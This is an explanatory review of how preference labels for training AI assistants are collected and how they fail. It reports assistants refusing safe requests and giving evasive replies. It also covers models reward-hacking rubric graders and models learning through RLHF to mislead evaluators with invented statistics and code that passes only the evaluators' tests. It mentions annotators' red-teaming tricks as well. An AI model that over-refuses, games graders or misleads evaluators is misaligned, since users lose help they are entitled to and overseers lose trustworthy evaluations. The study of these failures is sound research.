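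Annotators on the harmlessness task had less written guidance than those on the helpfulness task. On Slack, the researchers suggested tricks, such as thanking the model for bank-robbery advice it had supposedly given the day before and asking for more tips. They also warned annotators about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

Bai and colleagues had annotators pick the more harmful response because other research at Anthropic needed conversations in which people had fully tricked a model. The project produced about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, a little over a third as many as for helpfulness.

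Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels or only on harmlessness labels did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind. Training on a mixture of the two worked far better, especially for large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that these reward models may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly. If so, they are likely to apply the wrong standard when an innocent question resembles a red-teaming prompt.

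To see what had gone wrong, the researchers compared an assistant's reward scores during reinforcement learning with the range of scores for responses in the labeled data. The assistant's average score rose to the top end of that range on red-teaming prompts but stayed well inside it on helpfulness prompts. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness, which would make an assistant very hard to provoke into harmful responses but not very useful.

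### Nothing beats a flat refusal

A response like "I can't answer that" does no harm, so an annotator who looks only for harm can't mark it down. It is also easy to learn, because the assistant only has to recognize a harmful request and give the same reply every time, while being helpful requires a different answer for every question.

Suppose a user asks how to read their partner's text messages in secret. One response complies and explains how to install a spying app. Another is a flat refusal: "I can't answer that." The third is an explained refusal, which points out that secret monitoring is a serious invasion of privacy and may be illegal, and asks what is worrying the user. The table shows which response in each pair the reward model would learn to score higher. The new instruction, which Anthropic later gave annotators in its tests, was to prefer the less evasive of two similarly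 harmless responses.

| Pair | Old instruction: choose the more harmful response | New instruction: avoid harm, then avoid evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and flat refusal | Flat refusal | Flat refusal |
| Compliance and explained refusal | Explained refusal | Explained refusal |
| Flat refusal and explained refusal | No clear winner | Explained refusal |

Under the old instruction, the explained refusal in the last pair has at best an even chance of being preferred. An annotator who has to name the more harmful response may pick this longer one because it contains something to object to, such as a preachy tone or a hint about how people spy on each other.

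If annotators call the explained refusal more harmful 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the flat refusal a score 0.20 points higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would make it choose the flat refusal about 88% of the time. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001, which would do little to limit this shift.

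### Continuing from the worse response

Choosing the more harmful response looks like a backwards way to train a harmless assistant. For a single pair it makes no difference, because naming the worse of two responses also names the better one. Developers only have to swap the labels before training the reward model. (With three responses the trick fails, since knowing the worst doesn't tell you which of the other two is better.)

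In a conversation, though, the chosen response becomes part of the model's input for its next reply. If the model has just agreed to help with a robbery, it is more likely to keep helping.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose 30% of a model's first replies to harmful requests are good. After a good reply, 60% of its next replies are good, and after a bad reply only 10% are. Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons. At the fourth turn, about 36% of the responses annotators see will be good if they always continue from the better response, but only about 11% will be if they always continue from the worse one.

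The labels on these later pairs may all be correct, but the pairs compare one bad response with another. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. They wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, an approach they called "hostage negotiation".

The choice of models probably made the shortage worse. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons used responses from the model Anthropic had at the start of the project. The helpfulness data later included many responses from improved models, but the harmlessness data included few.

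Fixing only one of these problems would probably not have been enough. If annotators continued from the less harmful response but still judged only harm, many conversations would contain one flat refusal after another. If they preferred explained refusals but continued from the worse response, they would seldom see an explained refusal after the first turn. Bai and colleagues didn't test the two causes separately.

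### Conflicting accounts of the old instruction

Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable message it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They blamed this on annotators, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

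The main text of *Constitutional AI* describes the old instruction as choosing the more *harmless* response. A footnote adds that the evasiveness may also have come from asking for the more *harmful* response at each step. The first paper and the instructions it reprints describe the task as the footnote does. Both accounts imply the same label for a single pair, but a reader who saw only the main text would think that conversations had continued from the better response, and would miss half of the explanation.

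Anthropic may have used both versions at some point. The first paper mentions early trials in which annotators tried to provoke harmful responses but picked the least harmful one. This confused some of them and often led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues still recommended that other developers have annotators choose the better response, but thought the task would need clearer instructions about the conflict between its two goals.

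### What changed when annotators could penalize evasion

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic gave annotators the new instruction when they compared finished models, but did not relabel the old training data. The helpful-and-harmless model in these tests had therefore learned from labels that probably favored evasion, but annotators now rated it lower for evading.

Anthropic reported the results as Elo ratings, a chess scale on which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often annotators will prefer one to the other. The gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only model and the helpful-and-harmless model was much smaller than in the first paper.

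Changing the annotators' instructions can shrink this gap without changing the models. Suppose a helpful-only model gives harmful answers to 70 of 100 red-teaming prompts and thoughtful, harmless answers to the other 30, while a second model refuses all 100. Annotators told to consider only harm prefer the second model in the 70 cases and split evenly on the other 30, so it wins 85% of the time, a gap of about 300 Elo points. Annotators told to penalize evasion as well prefer the helpful-only model in those 30 cases, which lowers the second model's win rate to 70% and the gap to about 150 points.

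Bai and colleagues think something like this explains their result, but they changed more than the instruction. The new tests used different workers, supplied by the data-labeling company Surge AI. The team had also improved the underlying language models and trained the assistants from a different starting point. Any of these changes could have affected the gap.

The new tests themselves provide better evidence. Late in training, the helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness rating fell, even though the model was becoming less harmful on a separate 0-to-4 scale of absolute harm. The most likely explanation, which the researchers give, is that the model was becoming more evasive and annotators were following the instruction to penalize evasiveness. A change of workforce can't explain a fall measured within one set of tests. However, the absolute scores came from a language model trained to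 predict human ratings, and they covered only 64 prompts.

### More helpfulness prompts, and labels made by models

Anthropic first kept the labels unchanged and used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem. This gave the assistant more practice at answering but no information about which kind of refusal was better, which may be why its reply about poisoning still sounded scripted.

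*Constitutional AI* replaced all the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. A helpful-only model first answered red-teaming prompts, criticized its answers in light of written principles, and rewrote them. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of responses to harmful prompts. A language model then chose the better response in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Human annotators still supplied the helpfulness labels.

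Under one of the principles, the model judges which response is less harmful and then chooses the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The second criterion matters because a friendly person would hardly answer every awkward question with "I can't answer that," so the model can prefer a refusal that includes an explanation.

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was virtually never evasive, and annotators judged it more harmless than the one trained on human labels. But the labelers, the criterion they applied, and the responses they compared had all changed at once. The rewritten answers were rarely evasive, so the new model was already less likely to evade when it started training. People working under the new instruction might have produced equally good labels, but the team didn't test this by training a model on such labels.

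The new method could produce stock phrases too. When the researchers trained for too long, the assistant became harsh with people who made harmful requests, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage responses that accused people or overreacted. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading samples.

A labeling model may not need many principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant on labels from a model whose only instruction was, in effect, to do what is best for humanity. Annotators found the assistant almost as harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles. Longer lists gave finer control over particular kinds of harm, and a developer would probably want that control to discourage a specific fault such as evasion.

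### When detailed instructions still led to refusals

Sparse instructions don't fully explain the problem, because OpenAI had the same problem with detailed ones. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used annotators who had spent months labeling similar material under similar instructions. For each request, the annotators collected four responses from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. The guideline specified the scores for a good refusal, a wordy refusal, and a response with forbidden content.

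The first model trained on these labels refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the instructions, which called for varied responses but didn't specify how many safe requests should have a refusal among their examples. Only about a third did. Across the data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

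Each rating could have been correct, but the data lacked information about responses that annotators never saw, much as in Anthropic's conversations. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the lower-rated responses to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

Mu and colleagues also tried a method that relies much less on human labels. They broke their policy on safe behavior into simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology", "the response refuses" or "the response judges the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. A formula then combined these probabilities with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

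total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × (probability of statement 1) + w₂ × (probability of statement 2) + ...

The researchers chose the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) so that ideal responses scored above flawed ones, and flawed ones above unacceptable ones. They needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to tune the questions put to the language model. The rules score every response during training, so a needless refusal loses points as soon as the assistant produces it.

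The table compares three assistants. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Safe requests not refused | Responses without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Helpfulness labels and corrected human safety labels | 84.7% | 100% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals but made the assistant somewhat less safe. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of responses from the rule-trained assistant and 0.2% of those from the one trained on human safety labels. Whether fewer refusals justify this increase depends on how dangerous the extra unsafe responses are.

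OpenAI reduced the number of refusals, but its rules still taught the assistant to refuse without giving reasons. For requests that the assistant should refuse outright, the ideal response was a brief apology and a statement that it couldn't help. Under Anthropic's new instruction, that response would rank below an equally harmless refusal that gave reasons.

### Rewarding useful refusals

OpenAI changed its approach in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it too sensitive to wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way, for technical details on igniting a compound used in fireworks. The model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when the same request was worded slightly more bluntly.

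Their method, called safe completion, gives each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. A flat refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while an explained refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.5 would now get a higher reward of 0.5.

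Multiplication also lets helpfulness make up for a minor safety violation. A very detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 would earn 0.54, slightly more than the explained refusal. This may have happened in practice. In a controlled experiment, the model trained with safe completions was slightly less safe than a refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were mostly minor.

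The overall results favored the new method. The researchers trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, then gave both 2,000 requests about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses, using their own judgment without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. They also tended to prefer the new model's balance between helping and avoiding harm.

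This is the strongest evidence that changing the criterion for a good refusal improves an assistant, because the design rules out most other explanations. It doesn't show that new instructions for annotators alone would be enough, since the researchers also changed the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning.

### Old labels and current refusal rates

Anthropic made its comparison data public, so other developers could train on the same labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), by its own account probably the first outside audit of a preference dataset, cites earlier work suggesting that such training can make models refuse harmless requests. It also cites evidence that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is sharper for some demographic groups. People in those groups may therefore get more needless refusals, which an average refusal rate would hide.

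*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broad shift in training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes how the model refuses without changing which requests it refuses. A developer can therefore fix evasive wording without reducing the number of refusals.

A brief search found no general rate of needless refusal for the assistants of 2026, and any such rate would depend heavily on the requests tested. OpenAI's model trained with human safety labels refused about 15% of safe requests in the researchers' evaluation, but only 4.5% on XSTest. XSTest is a public set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The researchers' evaluation contained 283 safe requests, 198 of them from XSTest. If the model refused the XSTest questions at the same rate in both tests, it must have refused roughly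 40% of the other 85. Those came from real conversations that an automated filter had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged safe.

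## Is it better to rate several qualities separately or to give one overall preference?

Most preference labels record only an overall winner, but developers have also separated the qualities in different ways. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

Suppose a user asks what to see in Lisbon in two days. Response A describes twelve sights with their opening hours, one of which is wrong. Response B describes four sights and makes no mistakes. The table shows what an annotator might record in each format.

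| Format | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Holistic choice | B is better |
| Separate scales, from 1 to 5 | Correctness: 3 for A, 5 for B. Completeness: 5 and 2. Clarity: 3 and 4 |
| Yes-or-no rules for every prompt | Whether each response contains a false statement, insults the user, and so on |
| Checklist for this prompt | Whether each response fits into two days, gives opening hours, groups sights by neighborhood, and so on |

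Projects often combine formats. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, answered yes-or-no questions about each output as well as ranking them.

### Who sets the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so someone has to combine the separate ratings. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₙrₙ

Each r is a rating for one quality, and each w is the weight that the developer gives it. Two developers could use the same ratings of the Lisbon answers and reach opposite conclusions:

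| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Second developer's weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Both sets of weights are defensible. The first developer may worry about tourists arriving at a closed museum, while the second may expect them to check the opening hours anyway. If clarity keeps its weight of 0.2, the ranking reverses when the weight on completeness exceeds 0.36.

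When annotators give one overall preference, each makes their own trade-off between the qualities, and nobody knows how. If they rate the qualities separately, whoever sets the weights makes that trade-off for everyone, but the developer can at least see the weights, argue about them, and change them later without buying new labels.

The weights used to combine separate ratings aren't always based on careful thought about how much each quality should matter. When NVIDIA trained a reward model on five scales for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it tried weights from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each scale and looked for the best score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. A full search covers about four million combinations (21⁵). The benchmark score therefore determined how much accuracy counted against brevity.

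A weighted sum also lets a response make up for any fault by being good enough in other ways. Developers who don't want this can set a limit that applies however helpful the response is.

### From rules to separate reward models

DeepMind's Sparrow was an early assistant trained on yes-or-no rules. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. They asked each annotator to get the model to break one particular rule, and recorded whether it did. They used these labels to train a second model to estimate whether a response broke a given rule, and used that model alongside an ordinary reward model trained on preferences. People who then tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards also scored responses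 against separate statements, but a language model did most of the judging.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark where long answers were irrelevant, repetitive or false, and note missing information. They trained a reward model for each group of faults, and some of these models scored answers sentence by sentence. A false sentence could therefore lower the reward for that sentence alone, whereas a single overall label penalizes the whole answer. They could also make answers shorter by giving relevance more weight.

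In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model R on the first set of labels and a cost model C, which scores harm, on the second. Reinforcement learning then maximized R - λC. The developer set a limit on average harm instead of setting the weight λ, which rose when harm was above the limit and fell when it was below. Annotators agreed with each other more often on the separate questions than on a single overall one. This may be because they mostly saw the same strengths and faults but disagreed about which mattered more.

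### NVIDIA's ratings and preferences

Testing whether ratings or preferences make better training data requires both kinds of label on the same responses. None of these projects collected both, but NVIDIA did. Its annotators rated each response in a pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two responses on the six-point scale that NVIDIA later reused for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and explained their choice. NVIDIA asked for three to five annotators per pair.

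To clean the preferences, the company kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and averaged them. It then discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise was inevitable, because the cleaning removed the verdicts that differed most.

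NVIDIA then trained reward models from the same starting model on different parts of the data. It tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better response is known.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting more | 92.7 |
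| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences inferred from ratings | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then collected preferences | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences did about equally well once training accounted for the strength of the preferences. The four extra scales did not help, even though NVIDIA had tuned their weights on the benchmark itself. Combining ratings and preferences gave the best score, 0.7 points above helpfulness ratings alone.

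These differences are small. A score of 93 on a test of this size has a margin of error of about one point, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all were tested on the same pairs. NVIDIA also learned that 42 of its prompts overlapped with RewardBench, mostly because of shared templates. Without them, the combined model scored 93.3. The ratings-only model has no matching figure, so the gain from combining could be smaller than 0.7.

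Cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of rating format. The combined model's score fell to 92.7 when NVIDIA put back the pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when it also used every annotator's verdict.

The preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. NVIDIA also trained one assistant directly on the collected preferences and another on preferences inferred from the ratings. The first won 52.8% of comparisons with an older version of GPT-4, and the second won 47.7%. Both did worse than the model they started from, which won 55.7%, though they improved on another benchmark. A language model picked the winner in all these tests.

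Ratings have a different advantage in that they can be interpreted on their own. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. NVIDIA's best preference-based model gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, which are only useful for comparing responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to remove bad responses from a dataset needs scores from a ratings-based model.

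Annotators in the study gave their overall preference right after rating both responses on five scales. The guideline told them to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Because the overall preference was itself based on a weighted rubric, the study does not test considered ratings against gut feeling.

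Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose annotators had no such order to follow, also combined ratings and preferences, counting both as votes on the same question. Agreement hardly changed (0.45, compared with 0.44 for preferences alone). NVIDIA's method of training on one kind of label and then the other may work better because it doesn't depend on both measuring the same thing.

### A checklist for each prompt

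A general scale for correctness is little help to someone who doesn't know the right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a checklist for each prompt. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. Two of the seven items on its checklist are essential: applying the right formula, which gives 780 units, and recommending only about 150 units at first. Others require the patient's data or the reason for a partial dose.

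A language model judges whether a response satisfies each item, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. A response that applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data, but then recommends all 780 units at once, fails the other five items. It still earns 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 32%, although a doctor would probably give it none.

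Perhaps for this reason, having the judge read the whole checklist and then give the response a single rating from 1 to 10 worked better overall than the weighted sum. Removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional did not lower performance on a medical benchmark (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them).

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed that benchmark, HealthBench, with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with about 48,000 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues used part of HealthBench for training and 1,000 other conversations for testing, which let them compare physicians' criteria with those from a language model.

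| What the judge used during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A checklist written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a model-written checklist each raised the score by about eight points, and using both raised it by twelve. The model's checklist did as well as the physicians' only when the model had a good answer to work from, so expert knowledge was still needed. In the main experiments, one generic checklist for all prompts did worse than a separate checklist for each prompt.

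HealthBench grades responses with checklists, which favors models trained on checklists. Training with checklists also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but the relative improvement over simple ratings was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Checklists can also be useful where questions have a single correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which training on both automatically checked problems and rubric-graded questions did better than training on either alone.

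Experts who grade against written criteria still disagree. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of three leading language models with those of human experts on the same criteria. The models' agreement with the experts was between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. This is within the range of agreement among human experts on HealthBench and a similar benchmark. These figures don't show whether two physicians would write the same checklist.

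### When one impression colors every score

Rating several qualities separately is only useful if annotators can judge each one separately. The halo effect can interfere with this, because an overall impression influences judgments of individual qualities, even when those qualities are independent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the definition of the effect to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

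Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs that one flaw in a language model's response can affect how annotators judge its other qualities. Their annotators answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written to a different request. Such a response is off topic, but it should not contain more false statements. Annotators marked these responses as false and self-contradictory more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

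The annotators who marked errors didn't give overall scores, so dropping the overall question wouldn't have prevented the effect. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, several examples and training could reduce it. A developer could also assign each quality to a different annotator, though each annotator would still form an impression of the whole response. Using language models instead of people doesn't solve the problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model rated business models 12 to 13 points higher when the prompt named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer than when it named someone unknown.

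Overall scores can also hide factual errors almost completely. Hosking and colleagues asked a second group of annotators to rate the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. Even an imperfect question about accuracy may therefore be better than none. But annotators agreed least about factual errors (0.64, on a scale like kappa's) and most about refusals (0.94), so accuracy, the quality that most needs its own question, is also one of the hardest to judge.

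The order of questions also matters. Hosking and colleagues confirmed that earlier questions influenced their annotators' later answers, an effect called priming. NVIDIA's annotators might therefore have given different preferences if they had not rated five scales first.

### What the extra detail costs

In NVIDIA's project, each annotator gave ten ratings, a preference and a written reason for every pair, while an overall preference alone would have needed one click. Quality control adds more work. For the first *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators supplied the ratings and at least two people reviewed each rating. Judging by NVIDIA's results, a developer who only wants a more accurate reward model has little reason to pay for all five scales. The scales are easier to justify if the developer wants to change the trade-off between qualities later or find out why a response scored badly.

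Writing a checklist for each prompt takes a lot of work, but the same checklist can grade every response to that prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' checklists averaged 7.5 items, and training sampled 16 responses each time a prompt came up. Judging every item separately takes about 120 yes-or-no decisions each time, far too many for people, so language models do the grading. Stronger models cost more to run, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as part of the reason developers often use weak ones.

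### Passing the checklist without getting better

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade its responses against checklists. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the items newly marked as satisfied by the training grader all three panel models rejected.

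With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, and in about a third of them, an item asked for two things and the grader gave credit for one. Splitting such items should help, though the researchers didn't test this. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench, so some of their measured gains may have come from responses that the grader credited but that didn't meet the checklist.

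A better grader can't make up for what the checklist leaves out. When the panel used the checklists to judge answers to medical questions, it preferred the model trained with the better grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the checklists it preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete (up 1.07 points on a seven-point scale) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91).

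About 90% of the checklists' weight went to including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it might mislead or ramble. In the Lisbon example, a model could learn to add opening hours for every museum because the checklist rewards including them, whether or not they are correct.

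The evidence so far on adding penalties, the obvious remedy, is discouraging. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without pitfall items in its training checklists. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes will matter. HealthBench may also be a poor test of such items, since about three quarters of its scoring weight rewards responses for what they include.

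Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much including the checklist in the prompt raised the probability of the model's checklist-guided answers. That gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, and measuring it requires no outside judge. The measure helps when the grader is weak, but it can't reveal a fault that the checklist doesn't cover.

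Overall preferences don't avoid the problem. The summarization model that learned to copy whole sentences was trained on overall choices, and its annotators preferred the results. With a checklist, a developer can at least see which items the model satisfies too easily and rewrite them. Finding a missing item requires a judge who works without the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel that compared answers on a few broad scales instead, including accuracy, relevance and conciseness. Their judges were also language models, and they trained each version only once, so the size of the decline is uncertain. They suggest reweighting the items, adding specific penalties or updating the checklist during training, but have not yet tested these changes.

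## Can annotators be instructed to check facts?

In 2022, Anthropic asked its annotators to check specific claims but expected them to do little checking. Its longer instructions told them to be very suspicious of any web link, because the assistant had no internet access and very often made websites up. One of the responses in the example about the cat and the dog was such a link. Yet annotators often preferred responses with links that didn't work, even though Bai and colleagues consider these links probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

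Clicking a link takes seconds, so lack of time can't fully explain this. The longer instructions were on a separate page, which some annotators may never have opened. Others may have noticed the dead link and still thought the rest of the response was better. The request for honesty probably still had some effect. After training, the larger models did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Bai and colleagues presume that their models became somewhat more honest because annotators were told to reward only honest responses. Annotators can reject a falsehood they recognize without looking anything up.

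### Why checking often doesn't happen

Checking facts can cost annotators money. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quick conversations. If a comparison pays $1 and takes two minutes, an annotator earns $30 an hour. Adding a three-minute search to each comparison reduces that to $12 an hour.

Hourly pay removes that penalty, but a manager can still push for speed. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, contracted raters of Google's AI earned $16 to $21 an hour. One told the Guardian she felt pressure to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics, such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but doesn't directly affect its models.

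Annotators also have to notice that a claim needs checking, so an instruction to look up doubtful claims doesn't help with claims they don't doubt. In the election pair, someone who has no idea how many electors there are may suspect 270, but someone who dimly remembers that number from election night will not question it.

An annotator can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent, confident and well organized. These qualities often accompany accuracy, so relying on them makes some sense, but it favors the wrong answer when a false claim is well written.

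If annotators check only some of the time, the reward model may still learn the wrong preference. Suppose one response is confident and wrong, and the other is plain and right. Annotators who miss the error choose the wrong response 70% of the time, and those who find it always choose the right one. If they find the error in a share d of comparisons, then

P(right response wins) = d + 0.3 × (1 - d)

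The correct response wins most comparisons only if annotators catch more than about 29% of the errors. If they catch 20%, it wins 44% of the time, and the reward model still learns to score the false answer higher.

### How a confident tone hides errors

A confident tone can sway annotators even when they are asked directly about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to models' input to make some responses sound authoritative and persuasive and others cautious and uncertain. Other versions used simple or complex language. One group of annotators then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was factually incorrect. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

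Annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. Annotators also thought that cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. (The researchers left out refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction, rising from 3.5% to 24%.)

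Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In the study's first experiment, annotators rated more than 97% of the planted off-topic responses lower than the responses beside them. But a reader can see that a response is off topic without consulting anything, while checking a fact takes more work. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have biased their own labels, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased.

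A third group of annotators rated how assertive each response was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's overall quality scores. Annotators may have rewarded confidence, or better answers may have sounded more confident. Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. It was the only model that Hosking and colleagues describe as trained by RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, and they treat the result as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound surer than their quality warrants.

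### Careful people who still accept wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people whose only job was to decide whether a model's answer was correct. In one task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage and the two possible answers to the question, and they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

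The researchers compared answers from models before and after RLHF. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Earlier human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
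| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained with RLHF, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers on the reading task, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. The training had barely made the models more accurate.

The evaluators kept up their effort with both versions of the model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for each. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF-trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every comparison, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

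The trained models had become better at producing what evaluators looked for. In an answer about open-access journals, the model supported the wrong choice with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. On the programming task, a trained model's wrong program passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the evaluators' first test.

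The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could only search the passage for the relevant part. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much more time would have helped. They also used small models, with about seven billion parameters. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

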